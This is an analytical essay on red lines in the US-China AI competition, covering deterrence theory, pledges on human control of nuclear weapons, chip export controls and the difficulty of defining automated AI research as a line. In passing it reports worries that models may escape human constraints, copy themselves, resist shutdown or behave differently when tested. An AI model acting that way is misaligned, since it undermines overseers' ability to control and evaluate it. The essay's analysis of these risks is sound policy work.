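# Red lines in the AI competition between states, and how AI changes the red lines states already hold

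## What is a red line, and when does it work?

A red line is an act that a state says or implies it will answer with force or some other serious punishment. The familiar ones concern territory, nuclear weapons and attacks on armed forces, and most of them predate AI. But a state may come to see a rival's AI project as something to stop by force if the project gets far enough ahead. And as armed forces build AI into their sensors, weapons and command systems, an attack on a data centre can cross a red line the victim declared long ago.

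Three researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, stated the difficulty in a few sentences in November 2025. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, wrote that it is not clear what states' red lines on AI are. AI moves so fast, they reasoned, that a lead of several months could bring a massive strategic advantage, and the state left behind might strike its rival's AI infrastructure. They added that AI "will most likely complicate any conventional redlines an adversary has", and that how much it does so depends on how integral AI is to that adversary's military. They left these questions open:

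- If China were about to use a new, AI-created strategic weapon against Taiwan, would the United States strike first, and how?
- Once many states have powerful AI, how escalatory is an attack on an adversary's AI infrastructure?
- Are AI companies and scientists lawful targets in wartime, if their systems help with the fighting or with important logistics?
- If machines do most of the fighting, will states resort to force more readily because fewer people die?

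Generous and colleagues cite no government's doctrine to show that the lines are unclear. In their paper as a whole, they argue for changing what the national laboratories do and how the country pays for that work. The passage is best read as questions from people close to the planning, who say dozens of conversations with national security leaders prompted the paper.

A "conventional redline" is one that the adversary would hold whether or not AI existed. "Conventional" has its everyday sense here, not its military sense of non-nuclear. Some of the gravest conventional redlines are nuclear, such as the line against attacking a state's nuclear missiles or the systems that control them, so "established red line" is a safer name.

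A state draws a red line to deter another party, which means persuading it not to act because the act would bring it too much harm or would probably fail. Strategists call the first method punishment and the second denial. Mines and anti-ship missiles around an island deter by denial, because the invasion fleet might never get ashore. A threat to freeze the invader's foreign reserves or bomb its ports deters by punishment. A red line relies mainly on punishment, so whether it works depends largely on the party being threatened. That party has to notice the threat, weigh it and be able to hold back, which is why Generous and colleagues doubt that deterrence would mean much against an AI outside human control. It also has to expect that the victim will know whom to blame. Finally, the threat has to be credible, meaning that the party believes the state will carry it out.

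### Why some lines hold

*Coercion Theory* (2020), an introduction for military practitioners, traces the modern study of such threats to the economist Thomas Schelling's 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. Schelling began its second chapter, *The Art of Commitment*, with the difference between defending a homeland and defending anywhere else. Nobody seemed to doubt that federal troops would defend California, but he had heard Frenchmen doubt that American troops would defend France. The army was the same in both cases, so the doubt had to be about intentions. When Churchill said that the British would fight on the beaches, nobody supposed that he had deliberated over whether this was the right policy. Declaring war on Germany over Poland, by contrast, was a decision, and an adversary could imagine it going the other way.

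Schelling also argued that the United States would have to defend California even if the rest of the country did not much care for it, because once the Soviet Union had taken it unopposed, no promise to fight for Oregon or Texas would be credible. Defending such a line keeps a state's other lines credible. Abroad, a state has to deliberately link the defence of a territory to its other commitments, and the link exists only if the adversary accepts it. Schelling thought Western governments helped Moscow establish such a link with China by talking for a decade about a single Sino-Soviet bloc, as though an attack on China must bring in the Soviet Union.

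Weapons can also gain some of California's status if they are based on home soil. If the United States kept all its missiles on ships, an enemy might sink a ship even when it would never dare to bomb Massachusetts. Attacking the same missiles would look far riskier if they were on American soil. The same reasoning applies to data centres, which a state can build at home or in a friendly country.

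When a threat is hard to believe, a state can make it more credible by removing its own alternatives to carrying it out. Schelling's standard example is an army that burns the bridge behind it, so the enemy can no longer hope it will retreat. Chiang Kai-shek did something similar in the 1950s when he moved a large part of his best troops to Quemoy (now usually called Kinmen), an island just off the Chinese coast. Evacuating them under fire would have been extremely difficult, so they would have had to fight, and the United States would probably have had to help them. Schelling thought that when deterrence fails, it is usually because the adversary saw an option that the American government had neglected to close off to itself.

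Simple lines also hold better than complicated ones. The Isegoria blog post *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* reproduces a later passage from Schelling's book, on limiting nuclear weapons in war. A rule against using any nuclear weapons needs no explaining, but a rule allowing a few leads straight to haggling over whether the limit is ten or eleven and how near a village one may fall. National borders and rivers also make simple lines, since both sides can see where they are without an agreement.

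Nigel Gould-Davies, writing about Western anxiety over Russia's red lines, argued that the term is misleading because it implies fixed limits on what a state will accept. In his view, what states say, and even believe, they will not accept can change radically and quickly. This is a good objection to treating a red line as a fact about a country that intelligence analysts can discover. It is a weaker objection to Schelling's account, in which a red line consists of what each side expects of the other, because expectations can change too.

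### How adversaries get round a line

Schelling worried mainly about whether anyone would believe the threat. But an adversary may believe it completely and still gain by taking something the threat does not quite cover. In *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, the political scientist Dan Altman (2015) described crises as contests in which one side sets red lines and the other looks for ways to advance without attacking.

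The usual method is the fait accompli, which means taking a limited gain without permission in the hope that the other side will give way rather than escalate. Altman (2018), in *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence*, explained it with a robber and a rich man holding his wallet. The robber can shoot him and take the wallet, which is brute force. He can threaten to shoot and wait for the man to hand it over, which is coercion. Or he can grab the wallet and bet that the man will not attack him to get it back. He does not need a credible threat to grab the wallet, though one helps him keep it. Russia made the same kind of bet when it seized Crimea in 2014.

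Altman's thesis lists four weaknesses that make a line vulnerable, all of which appear in efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. A line is arbitrary if nothing distinguishes it from the points on either side. A 20 per cent limit on uranium enrichment is arbitrary because any government would find it hard to start a war over 21 per cent. A line is imprecise if the parties can dispute where it runs. Israel promised not to be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons to the Middle East, and in 1968 its ambassador told American officials that a weapon nobody had tested or announced had not been introduced. A line is incomplete if it does not cover every way to the same end, as when a state forbids its rival to extract plutonium but not to enrich uranium, which can also lead to a bomb. And a line is hard to verify if the state that drew it cannot tell when someone has crossed it, as with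 small centrifuge plants, which are easy to hide. Generous and colleagues fear that AI will make this last weakness worse, through cyberattacks and biological weapons that are very difficult to trace.

The evidence that adversaries seek out such gaps comes mostly from disputes over land. Altman studied all seizures of territory by fait accompli since 1918 and found that two-thirds of them targeted a gray area, either an ambiguous stretch of border or an island between two states. States gained territory by fait accompli far more often than through threats. He also counted 36 seizures of islands. Only one, the Falklands, led to war, and no third party fired a shot for the victim in any of them. The two-thirds figure does not by itself prove that gray areas tempt states to act, since quarrels over land tend to arise where ownership is unclear. But it is hard to explain why only one island seizure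 led to war unless victims find these losses unusually difficult to answer with force. There is no comparable count for disputes over technology.

In salami tactics, a state advances repeatedly in steps that are each too small to justify a response. Athenarium, a website, quotes Schelling's example of a child who is told not to go in the water and begins by sitting on the bank with his feet in. The lecture notes *Credible Commitments* describe a scenario set in Cold War Berlin. Border clashes give the Soviet Union an excuse to send in a division to keep order. It then closes the corridor to West Berlin in the name of sovereignty, and East Germany offers to supply the starving city. At each step, someone in the West has to ask whether this is an invasion yet. According to *Salami Tactics* (2021), each step matters because it could lead to further gains, and the victim's choice is harder if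 only a direct military confrontation can reverse the step. Since 1918, however, most land grabs have been single events, and long series of them have been rare.

The American red line in Syria had several of these weaknesses. On 20 August 2012 President Barack Obama said that a red line for the United States would be seeing "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized", and that this would change his calculus. *Red Lines for War* (2015) presents the statement as an attempt to show the Syrian president, Bashar al-Assad, that American resolve was real. The statement did not specify how much movement or use would cross the line, and it was even vaguer about the response. Reports of small chemical attacks followed in early 2013. American intelligence agencies took until June to conclude with high confidence that the Syrian government had used the nerve agent sarin, and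 the United States then promised the opposition more military support. On 21 August 2013 sarin killed more than 1,400 people in the suburbs of Damascus, by the American government's estimate.

Obama prepared air strikes, then asked Congress to authorise them. Before it voted, the United States and Russia agreed a plan under which Syria would give up its chemical weapons, and international inspectors oversaw the removal and destruction of the roughly 1,300 tonnes it declared. The red line had failed to deter Syria from using chemical weapons, but the threat behind it still had some force, because Assad and his Russian backers had reason to think the strikes might come. The disarmament was also incomplete. Syrian forces went on using chlorine, an industrial chemical that was not part of the declared arsenal, as a weapon, and in April 2017 they used sarin again.

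### Clear lines and vague ones

Greater precision might not have helped Obama, because an exact red line can show an adversary how far it can go. Five weeks after Obama's remark, the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, drew a red line on a chart at the United Nations, at a given stage of uranium enrichment, and implied that Israel would use force if Iran went past it (Robinson, Diehl and Pack, *Crossing the Red Line*). Iran kept its stock of medium-enriched uranium below the amount Netanyahu had in mind, partly by converting some of it to another chemical form. Meanwhile it installed more and better centrifuges, which would have shortened the time needed for the final steps to a bomb. Lebovic (2016), in *Red Lines and Green Lights*, thought that early efforts to stop an Iranian bomb had focused too much on setting such a line, and saw in them the same preference for tangible indicators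 that had led Cold War analysts to count weapons and neglect Soviet goals.

A precise red line also commits the state that draws it. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy announced that the United States would treat any nuclear missile launched from Cuba against any country in the western hemisphere as a Soviet attack requiring a "full retaliatory response", although his own defence policy called for responses in proportion to the provocation. Schelling did not know whether Kennedy meant it, but thought that just saying it must have made all-out war after a single explosion somewhat more likely. Backing out of such a commitment is also hard, because one that a government could cancel with a sentence would not have impressed anyone. Altman and Powers, in *When Redlines Fail*, add that public threats can provoke the target into resisting, and that punishing too early removes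 its reason to comply. They therefore opposed pre-emptive sanctions on Russia before its 2022 invasion of Ukraine, because the threat to punish an invasion could work only if Moscow also expected to escape the worst sanctions by not invading.

The alternative is strategic ambiguity, in which a state deliberately leaves unclear what would trigger a response or what the response would be. In 1954 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, proposed that the United States should not let an enemy know in advance when, where and how it would react to aggression. An adversary that does not know where the line is may hold back even from acts that the state would have tolerated. The danger is that it guesses wrong, and the standard example is China's entry into the Korean War in 1950. In Schelling's reading, if Chinese forces had entered early and conspicuously, the United Nations troops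 advancing through North Korea might have stopped and settled for the territory they already held. China instead hid its armies and attacked by surprise, which gave it great tactical advantages but did not deter the advance.

A red line can be ambiguous about the response without being ambiguous about the act. The North Atlantic Treaty is fairly definite about the act, an armed attack on a member in Europe or North America, but it lets each ally take such action as it deems necessary. This reduces the trade-off without removing it. An adversary knows what would cross the line and can't predict the response, but it can still look for actions short of an armed attack.

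American policy on Taiwan is vague in both respects. The United States ended its defence treaty with the island when it recognised the government in Beijing. Under the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979, it regards any attempt to settle Taiwan's future by other than peaceful means as a matter of "grave concern", sells the island arms and keeps the capacity to resist force against it. The Act does not promise that the United States will fight. President Biden said several times that American forces would defend the island, and each time his officials said that policy had not changed. The vagueness is meant to discourage Beijing from invading and Taipei from provoking a war by declaring independence, since neither can be sure whether American forces would intervene. Critics who want an explicit guarantee argue that a Chinese leader impatient to act may take the ambiguity as a sign that the United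 States would stay out. China has not invaded, but nobody can say how much of that is due to the ambiguity and how much to the difficulty of landing an army across more than a hundred kilometres of sea.

Kinmen, where Chiang once put his best troops, is a weak spot in this arrangement. The Act defines Taiwan as the main island and the Pescadores, and does not mention Kinmen or the nearby Matsu islands. Altman says planners should take a sudden seizure of these islands as seriously as an invasion or blockade. He does not think a clearer statement from Washington would solve the problem, and often prefers a tripwire, meaning troops placed where an attacker cannot avoid fighting them, as in West Berlin. But he warns that sending troops can be provocative, and that putting Americans in such a place may not be worth the risk.

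## Which red lines have states drawn about AI?

The United States and China have had more than seventy years to learn what the other will tolerate over Taiwan, but on AI they have exchanged only a handful of sentences, most of them since 2022. People apply the term "red line" to quite different kinds of statements about AI. Some are limits that a state accepts for itself, such as a promise that a person will always decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Others are demands on a rival, such as an end to restrictions on chip sales. Only a third kind, a threat to attack if a rival's AI goes too far, would plainly be a red line, though a demand can become one if the state attaches a punishment to it.

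### Limits on AI in nuclear command

The most definite limit concerns nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". In the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Biden's national security adviser said this was the first time the two countries had made such a statement.

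Both governments published the sentence on nuclear weapons, which contains the only limit on military AI that appears in both accounts of the meeting. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), the leaders also stressed the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) omits that passage.

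The limit is narrow because it covers only the choice to use nuclear weapons. AI could detect a possible threat, judge what it is, prepare options and transmit the order without breaching the Lima wording. The two governments also did not define human control. A president with a few minutes to approve a computer's recommendation is in control in one sense, but may have little basis for refusing it. The statement includes no means of checking compliance and no penalty for a breach.

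The United States, Britain and France had already gone further in July 2022, when they promised to keep "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. "Informing" covers early warning and analysis, which the Lima sentence omits, although each state still judges for itself which actions are critical. About sixty countries endorsed nearly the same words at a summit on military AI in Seoul in September 2024. China attended but did not endorse them, and two months later it accepted the narrower wording in Lima. It may want to keep the option of using AI in warning and planning, or it may have disliked a text that American allies had drafted.

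Britain made a separate promise in 2022 that human political control of its nuclear weapons would continue "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems". The promise openly allows for AI in those systems. Russia joined neither the Western pledge nor the Lima statement. Its nuclear doctrine of November 2024 reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president but has no clause on AI. In 2025, the UN General Assembly passed a non-binding resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, over the objections of several nuclear-armed states.

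### Limits on autonomous weapons, and on AI in general

States agree less about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, set 2026 as the deadline for a treaty banning those that operate without human control. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for more talks, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea against. Russia argues that the existing laws of war are enough.

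Britain has also resisted a new treaty, although it rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". France said in 2019 that it would not build fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it accepts partly autonomous ones under human command. Neither country specifies how much human involvement is enough. China said in 2018 that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but not on developing them. Its definition that year covered only weapons that met several conditions, including that nobody could stop them once they had started. Few armed forces would want such a weapon, so a ban based on that definition would restrict China very little.

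The broadest wording on human control came during Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, when he said that "AI must be kept under human control", according to *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, thought this echoed the Lima statement, although Xi's remark was his own rather than a joint statement like the one in Lima. In the same Chinese account, Trump said only that AI concerned the future of humanity and that the two countries should keep talking and cooperate more.

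Xi's sentence covers every kind of AI, civilian or military, but doesn't specify which systems are too dangerous to build or who must be in control. Lonergan points out that Beijing worries about what AI could do to the Communist Party's rule as well as to international security, so a Chinese official and an American one could both endorse human control but mean control by different people.

The American announcement covered a dialogue on "super intelligence" (the Trump administration's new name for AI) and a channel for reporting incidents. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, quickly set a boundary on the talks by rejecting "a globalist scheme of control" (Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The United States may still accept limits that it writes and polices itself, but his remark makes it unlikely to accept an international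 body that could enforce them.

### Lists that no state has adopted

Campaigners and scientists have written much more specific lists. The best known is the Global Call for AI Red Lines. More than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, launched it at the United Nations in September 2025. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do, and to set up ways to enforce the agreement. Their examples of what to ban include giving AI control of nuclear arsenals and building systems that copy themselves without permission or that people cannot shut down.

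These proposed prohibitions are universal. They apply equally to the signatories' own governments and to rivals, and no signatory can punish a state that ignores them. Nicolas Miailhe, who founded The Future Society, one of the groups behind the Call, has suggested starting smaller. In an interview published that October, *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？* (张, 2026), he urged Washington and Beijing to agree on common bottom lines for loss of control and malicious use, beginning with how they detect and respond to incidents. He also gave the main reason to doubt that a longer list would hold, which is that other countries have little incentive to slow down alone if one of the two refuses to be bound.

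AI companies have set limits too. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen of them promised to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Each promise binds only the company that made it, and that company can revise it. A foreign government can learn little from these promises about what a company's home state would do in a crisis.

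### Xi's four red lines

China's leaders do use the term for demands on a rival. In Lima, Xi named four red lines for the United States that he said "must not be challenged": the Taiwan question, democracy and human rights, China's path and system, and China's right to development. None of the four mentions AI.

Accounts differ on how new the list was. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has since traced it to Xi's meeting with Biden in Bali in 2022. The Lowy Institute's *Reading between the lines* treated it as a recent formula that the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, had tried out earlier on his American counterpart. Biden had two months left in office when Xi repeated the list to him, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Unpacking China's Four Red Lines* presents this as an attempt to set the terms for Trump's second administration.

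Xi did not say what China would do if the United States challenged any of the four red lines. In the same meeting he came closer to a threat over the Korean peninsula, where he said China "will not sit idly by" if its strategic security and core interests were in danger. The omission matters least for Taiwan, because a 2005 Chinese law already provides for "non-peaceful means" if the island secedes or if the chances of peaceful unification run out. No such law backs the other three, and it is very hard to tell what would cross them. Almost any American criticism of the Chinese government could count as a challenge to its path and system, but Beijing does not treat every such criticism as a crisis.

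By September 2026, China's account of the leaders' talks no longer included the list. Xi called China's position on Taiwan "clear-cut" and asked Trump to handle the issue with caution. On AI, he said the two countries should draw on each other's strengths, "not guard against each other", which was probably a complaint about chips.

### Chips and the right to development

Training and running advanced AI takes large numbers of specialised chips, and American companies design the best of them. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department stopped companies from selling China the most powerful ones, along with much of the equipment for making them. It applied the rules to many foreign products made with American technology and later tightened them several times. The controls are a form of denial, meant to keep the hardware needed for powerful AI systems out of China's reach. Washington has not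 told Beijing that it will punish China for building such a system.

Xi's fourth red line seems to be partly a response to this. In Lima he said that neither country should deprive the other of its right to development to stay ahead, and he criticised "small yard, high fences", the Biden administration's description of its technology controls. But "development" could mean China's whole economy, and Xi did not say how much restriction would cross the line. The controls had already been in force for two years, so if they did cross it, they did so long before he announced it.

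China has responded with economic restrictions. In 2023 it barred operators of important infrastructure from buying chips made by the American company Micron, and began requiring licences for exports of gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers use. When the United States widened its chip controls in December 2024, China banned sales of both metals to American buyers the next day. In October 2025 it announced much wider controls on rare earths, a group of metals whose processing it dominates. Officials would review case by case any export meant for advanced chips or for AI with possible military uses. The announcement came less than two weeks after the United States extended its own export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

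The pressure partly worked. Under a deal Trump and Xi made that autumn, Washington suspended the rule on subsidiaries for a year. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), China agreed to "effectively eliminate" its rare-earth controls and end its retaliation against American chip companies. Beijing described the same arrangement as a one-year suspension of its newest measures. In December 2025 Trump also agreed to let Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, sell China a more powerful chip than before. It is hard to say how much Chinese pressure influenced that decision, since Nvidia had lobbied for the sales and the US government was to take a quarter of the revenue.

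The United States and China have not settled the matter, and in September 2026 they extended the truce by only two months. According to ChinaTechNews' *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026), American officials complained that rare-earth deliveries were falling short, and the negotiators left technology restrictions for the next round. Madhani, Tang and Price (2026) reported in *Trump lays out the pomp for Xi but says little* that Xi still wanted looser limits on advanced chips.

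This looks like a working red line backed by economic punishment, though Beijing enforces it selectively. Beijing tolerated the original controls for months before retaliating in kind. The two countries were also fighting over tariffs, so part of the pressure over rare earths was unrelated to AI. Chinese regulators have reportedly told large companies to avoid some Nvidia chips they could legally buy, which suggests that the government cares at least as much about ending its dependence on American suppliers as about access to their products.

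### Taiwan's chip factories

The first of Xi's red lines, Taiwan, affects AI because American AI companies depend on chips made there. Nvidia relies mainly on TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes roughly nine-tenths of the world's most advanced chips, to manufacture its designs. TSMC has begun producing some in Arizona, but a blockade of Taiwan would still cut off much of the American companies' supply.

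China's claim to Taiwan is decades older than the island's chip industry, and the 2005 Anti-Secession Law does not mention chips. An invasion would not necessarily win China working factories, since they need Dutch machines, Japanese chemicals and engineers who might leave. But the industry means that a war would do more harm to the rest of the world. Some Taiwanese call it a "silicon shield", hoping that the United States would fight to protect the factories and that China would hesitate to wreck them. That protection could weaken if export controls keep TSMC's best chips from China, because Beijing would have less to lose from the factories' destruction and its rivals would have more.

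The two disputes overlapped in November 2024, when Washington ordered TSMC to stop shipping certain advanced chips to Chinese customers. From Beijing's point of view, a company on Chinese territory was helping a foreign power hold back China's development. Yet when Xi listed his four red lines in Lima only days later, he tied Taiwan to "independence" and the island's leaders rather than to the chip trade. In Washington two years later, he wanted a permanent halt to American arms sales to the island, according to Madhani and colleagues.

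### What leaders say is at stake

The case for expecting force over AI rests more on how leaders describe the gains from winning the race than on any threat. Vladimir Putin told Russian students in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world, and added that he did not want anyone to have a monopoly. In July 2026 Trump called AI much bigger than the internet and said that whoever was number one would win the race, according to IANS's *Trump says US must win AI race* (2026). Asked by a reporter in September whether the industry should slow down, he replied that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026).

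If a rival took that literally, it would have a strong reason to stop the winner before the race ended. But Trump was arguing against domestic regulation. He did not say what winning would allow the United States to do, or how the country would respond if China caught up. He also blamed the talk of danger on "negative forces" who were raising "things that won't happen".

One of those things appeared two months later in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal. Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) wrote in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance") that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan warned that during an intelligence explosion, AI could develop goals that people did not intend, and might even threaten human survival, and also that AI command systems leave less time for decisions, so an algorithm's mistake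 could quickly escalate a conflict.

The essay calls for "uncrossable" safety red lines, but the term does not imply a military threat here. Chinese officials also use it in domestic policy, for instance for the minimum area of farmland the country must keep. The essay does not say where the lines should run or what should happen to a state that crosses them, and it favors leaving industry room to experiment. It criticizes other governments over export controls and small clubs of countries that bypass the United Nations. Since a broad agreement is unlikely soon, it suggests starting with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings and disaster relief.

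That is far short of a threat to bomb a data centre, but it suggests that a government might one day object to a rival's AI because the system could escape control, and not only because it would help the rival. The two objections would lead to different red lines. If Beijing feared an American victory, it would watch how far ahead American companies were, whereas fear of an accident would force it to worry about reckless projects in any country, including its own.

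### Has any major power threatened force over a rival's AI?

The *Qiushi* essay, Trump's remarks of July and September 2026, and the official record of the Lima and Washington meetings contain no threat to attack a rival because of the AI it is building. Iran threatened American technology companies in 2026, but it was at war with the United States at the time. Private authors have proposed sabotaging a rival's AI project, but no major power publicly adopts such a proposal as policy in any of these texts.

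They are a small sample, however, and mostly concern two countries. Leaders' readouts are diplomatic documents that each government edits for the public. They would not include a classified war plan, or a warning made in a military journal, a Russian official's speech or a private message between governments. The absence of a threat is good evidence that Washington and Beijing have not made one central to their public diplomacy, but weak evidence about what either would do if it believed the other was about to gain a decisive lead.

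| State | Statement | Date | Kind of line | Stated consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Law against Taiwan's secession | March 2005 | Demand with a threat of force; does not mention AI | "Non-peaceful means" |
| France | No fully autonomous lethal weapons | April 2019 | Limit | None |
| Britain | Human political control of its nuclear weapons | June 2022 | Limit | None |
| United States, Britain, France | Human control over actions critical to "informing and executing" nuclear decisions | July 2022 | Limit | None |
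| United States, China | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | November 2024 | Limit | None |
| China | Four red lines: Taiwan, democracy and human rights, path and system, right to development | November 2024 | Demand | None in the statement; economic retaliation over chip controls in practice |
| Russia | President decides on nuclear use | November 2024 | Limit; does not mention AI | None |
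| United States | "Whoever wins AI wins" | September 2026 | Description of the stakes, not a line | None |
| China | AI "must be kept under human control" | September 2026 | Limit, for all states | None |
| China (Party journal) | "Uncrossable" safety red lines for AI | November 2026 | Proposed limit, for all states | None |

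## Why are red lines on AI so hard to read?

A government that wanted to threaten force over a rival's AI would first have to decide which act to forbid. David Abecassis set out what such a line needs in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American non-profit that wants governments to stop companies from building superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at almost all cognitive tasks. Abecassis was criticising Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal that states deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage such projects. Three of his conditions for successful deterrence concern the red line itself:

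- A rival cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the line.
- The state that drew the line can monitor it.
- That state can communicate it clearly.

The line against invading Taiwan meets all three fairly well. China cannot conquer the island without sending forces across the strait, satellites would detect the fleet gathering, and nobody needs a definition of an invasion. The line is weaker against smaller moves, such as a seizure of Kinmen, but both sides would recognise an invasion of Taiwan itself. In AI development, there may be no event that both sides would recognise as crossing a line.

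### Progress without a clear step

The most discussed candidate for a red line is automated AI research, also called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their successors with little or no human work. Better AI could do better research and so produce still better AI, and a state that started first might pull far ahead. Dan Hendrycks, who proposed MAIM with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, has suggested drawing the line at thousands of AIs doing fully automated research.

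Companies are approaching that point gradually. A state using salami tactics on a border has to plan its small steps, whereas an AI company takes them in its ordinary work, whenever a researcher hands another task to AI. Abecassis expects the speed-up that AI gives researchers to keep growing smoothly, which makes it hard to say at any moment that a company has crossed the line.

At Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, for example, AI writes more than 75 per cent of production code, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The share of code changes in which AI did about three-quarters of the work rose from 44 per cent in April 2026 to 91 per cent in September. Yet about 88 per cent of changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions. The lab may have crossed the line that summer if the test is who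 writes the code, but it is still far from a line based on whether people steer the work.

Google's own statements on automated AI research are mixed. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", but also found that some parts of the work were becoming automated, with humans still involved. Decrypt reported that month, in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, that Google's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. The new model scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

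In an interview published on 29 November, however, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. Faridi (2026), in *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement For Latest AI Capability*, traces the remarks to the Financial Times and reports that Kavukcuoglu also credited the approach with improving the lab's position against its competitors.

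Both statements can be true. AI can help a lot with writing and debugging code while the whole process, from first idea to finished model, takes about as long as before, for instance because experiments still have to wait for chips. In the interview, "recursive self-improvement" was also used loosely, for AI that helps scientists build its successors, which is much less than AI doing the research alone. The statements had different purposes too, since a safety report is meant to assess danger and an interview about fast releases is a chance to impress. But even if nobody at Google lied, an analyst in Beijing could take one statement as evidence that Google was nowhere near the line and the other as evidence that it had already crossed it.

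A rival that sees a country's AI improving faster can't conclude that machines have taken over the research, because people may have found a better technique. In April 2026 the research group Epoch AI fitted curves to four measures of AI capability. Its report, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), found strong evidence of acceleration in three of them, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn that the existing data, mostly scores on standard tests, may not reflect how much of their research companies have automated, and they propose metrics to track that automation.

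Experts also draw opposite conclusions from the same facts. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, summarises a July 2025 workshop. It found that some observers saw the use of AI in research as a sign that full automation was coming, while others saw it as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

### Abilities that nobody aimed for

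A government can forbid a rival to enrich uranium beyond the level power stations need, and the rival can still have nuclear power. Civilian and dangerous uses are harder to separate in AI. A company that trains a model to be better at programming, perhaps only to sell it to other businesses, also makes the model more useful for AI research. Abecassis concludes that a red line on dangerous abilities would have to be nearly as broad as the abilities themselves, so it would also forbid much of the work the rival has good commercial reasons to do.

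Developers often don't know what a new model will be able to do. For example, they have not been able to predict how good their next model will be at finding weaknesses in software. This makes deterrence harder, because a company that learns a model is over the line only after training it never knowingly chose to cross that line, and so a rival's threat could not have influenced that choice. The rival could still demand that the company delete the model or stop using it, but giving up a model is harder than not building it.

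Models also improve after their main training. Developers train them further and add scaffolding, software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. An inspector could test a model right after its main training and find nothing alarming, but the same model could cross the line months later with better scaffolding. Even the developers cannot fully foresee these gains.

Even people with access to the models struggle to write thresholds that someone could enforce. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, found that most existing thresholds for AI are qualitative. The common phrase "meaningful uplift", for example, means that a model gives real help to someone making a biological weapon, but it doesn't specify how much help is meaningful. Standard tests are a poor substitute because they show whether an ability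 exists but give little information about how likely or harmful its use would be. The experts also worried that models may behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. Nuclear reactors are easier to assess because engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail, whereas a general-purpose model can fail in ways nobody has thought of.

### Watching companies from abroad

Governments address red lines to other governments, but private companies build the most advanced American models. A government may not know how far its companies have progressed, and may not want to stop them. Abecassis suggests that a state may let its companies keep working towards superintelligence because it fears that any intervention would spoil its chance of winning. A rival would then have to guess whether the companies' work reflected national policy, commercial ambition or both.

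Some of what companies do is easy to see. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja point out that developing the most advanced models takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres that are too large and give off too much heat to hide easily underground. But in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits, Jason Ross Arnold argues that chips and buildings are unreliable guides to progress. A new algorithm, a new model design or a more efficient way of using data can matter just as much, and satellites can't photograph any of them.

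Arnold's main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released a model called R1 in January 2025. R1 cost much less to develop and needed much less infrastructure than leading American models. Its release shocked financial markets, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. The example is weaker than it looks because DeepSeek had previewed the model two months earlier and published technical papers about its methods. American officials could have seen much of this coming if they had been paying attention. A project that a company deliberately kept secret would be a harder test.

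The work is also spread across many labs. Arnold counts at least a dozen in the United States developing frontier models, the most advanced of their time, and more in Europe. The same red line could also be fairly easy for Beijing to monitor and very difficult for Washington. American labs have lax security and work in an open society, which helps Chinese spies. Chinese companies often publish their models, which makes monitoring easier for everyone, but their labs are harder to infiltrate.

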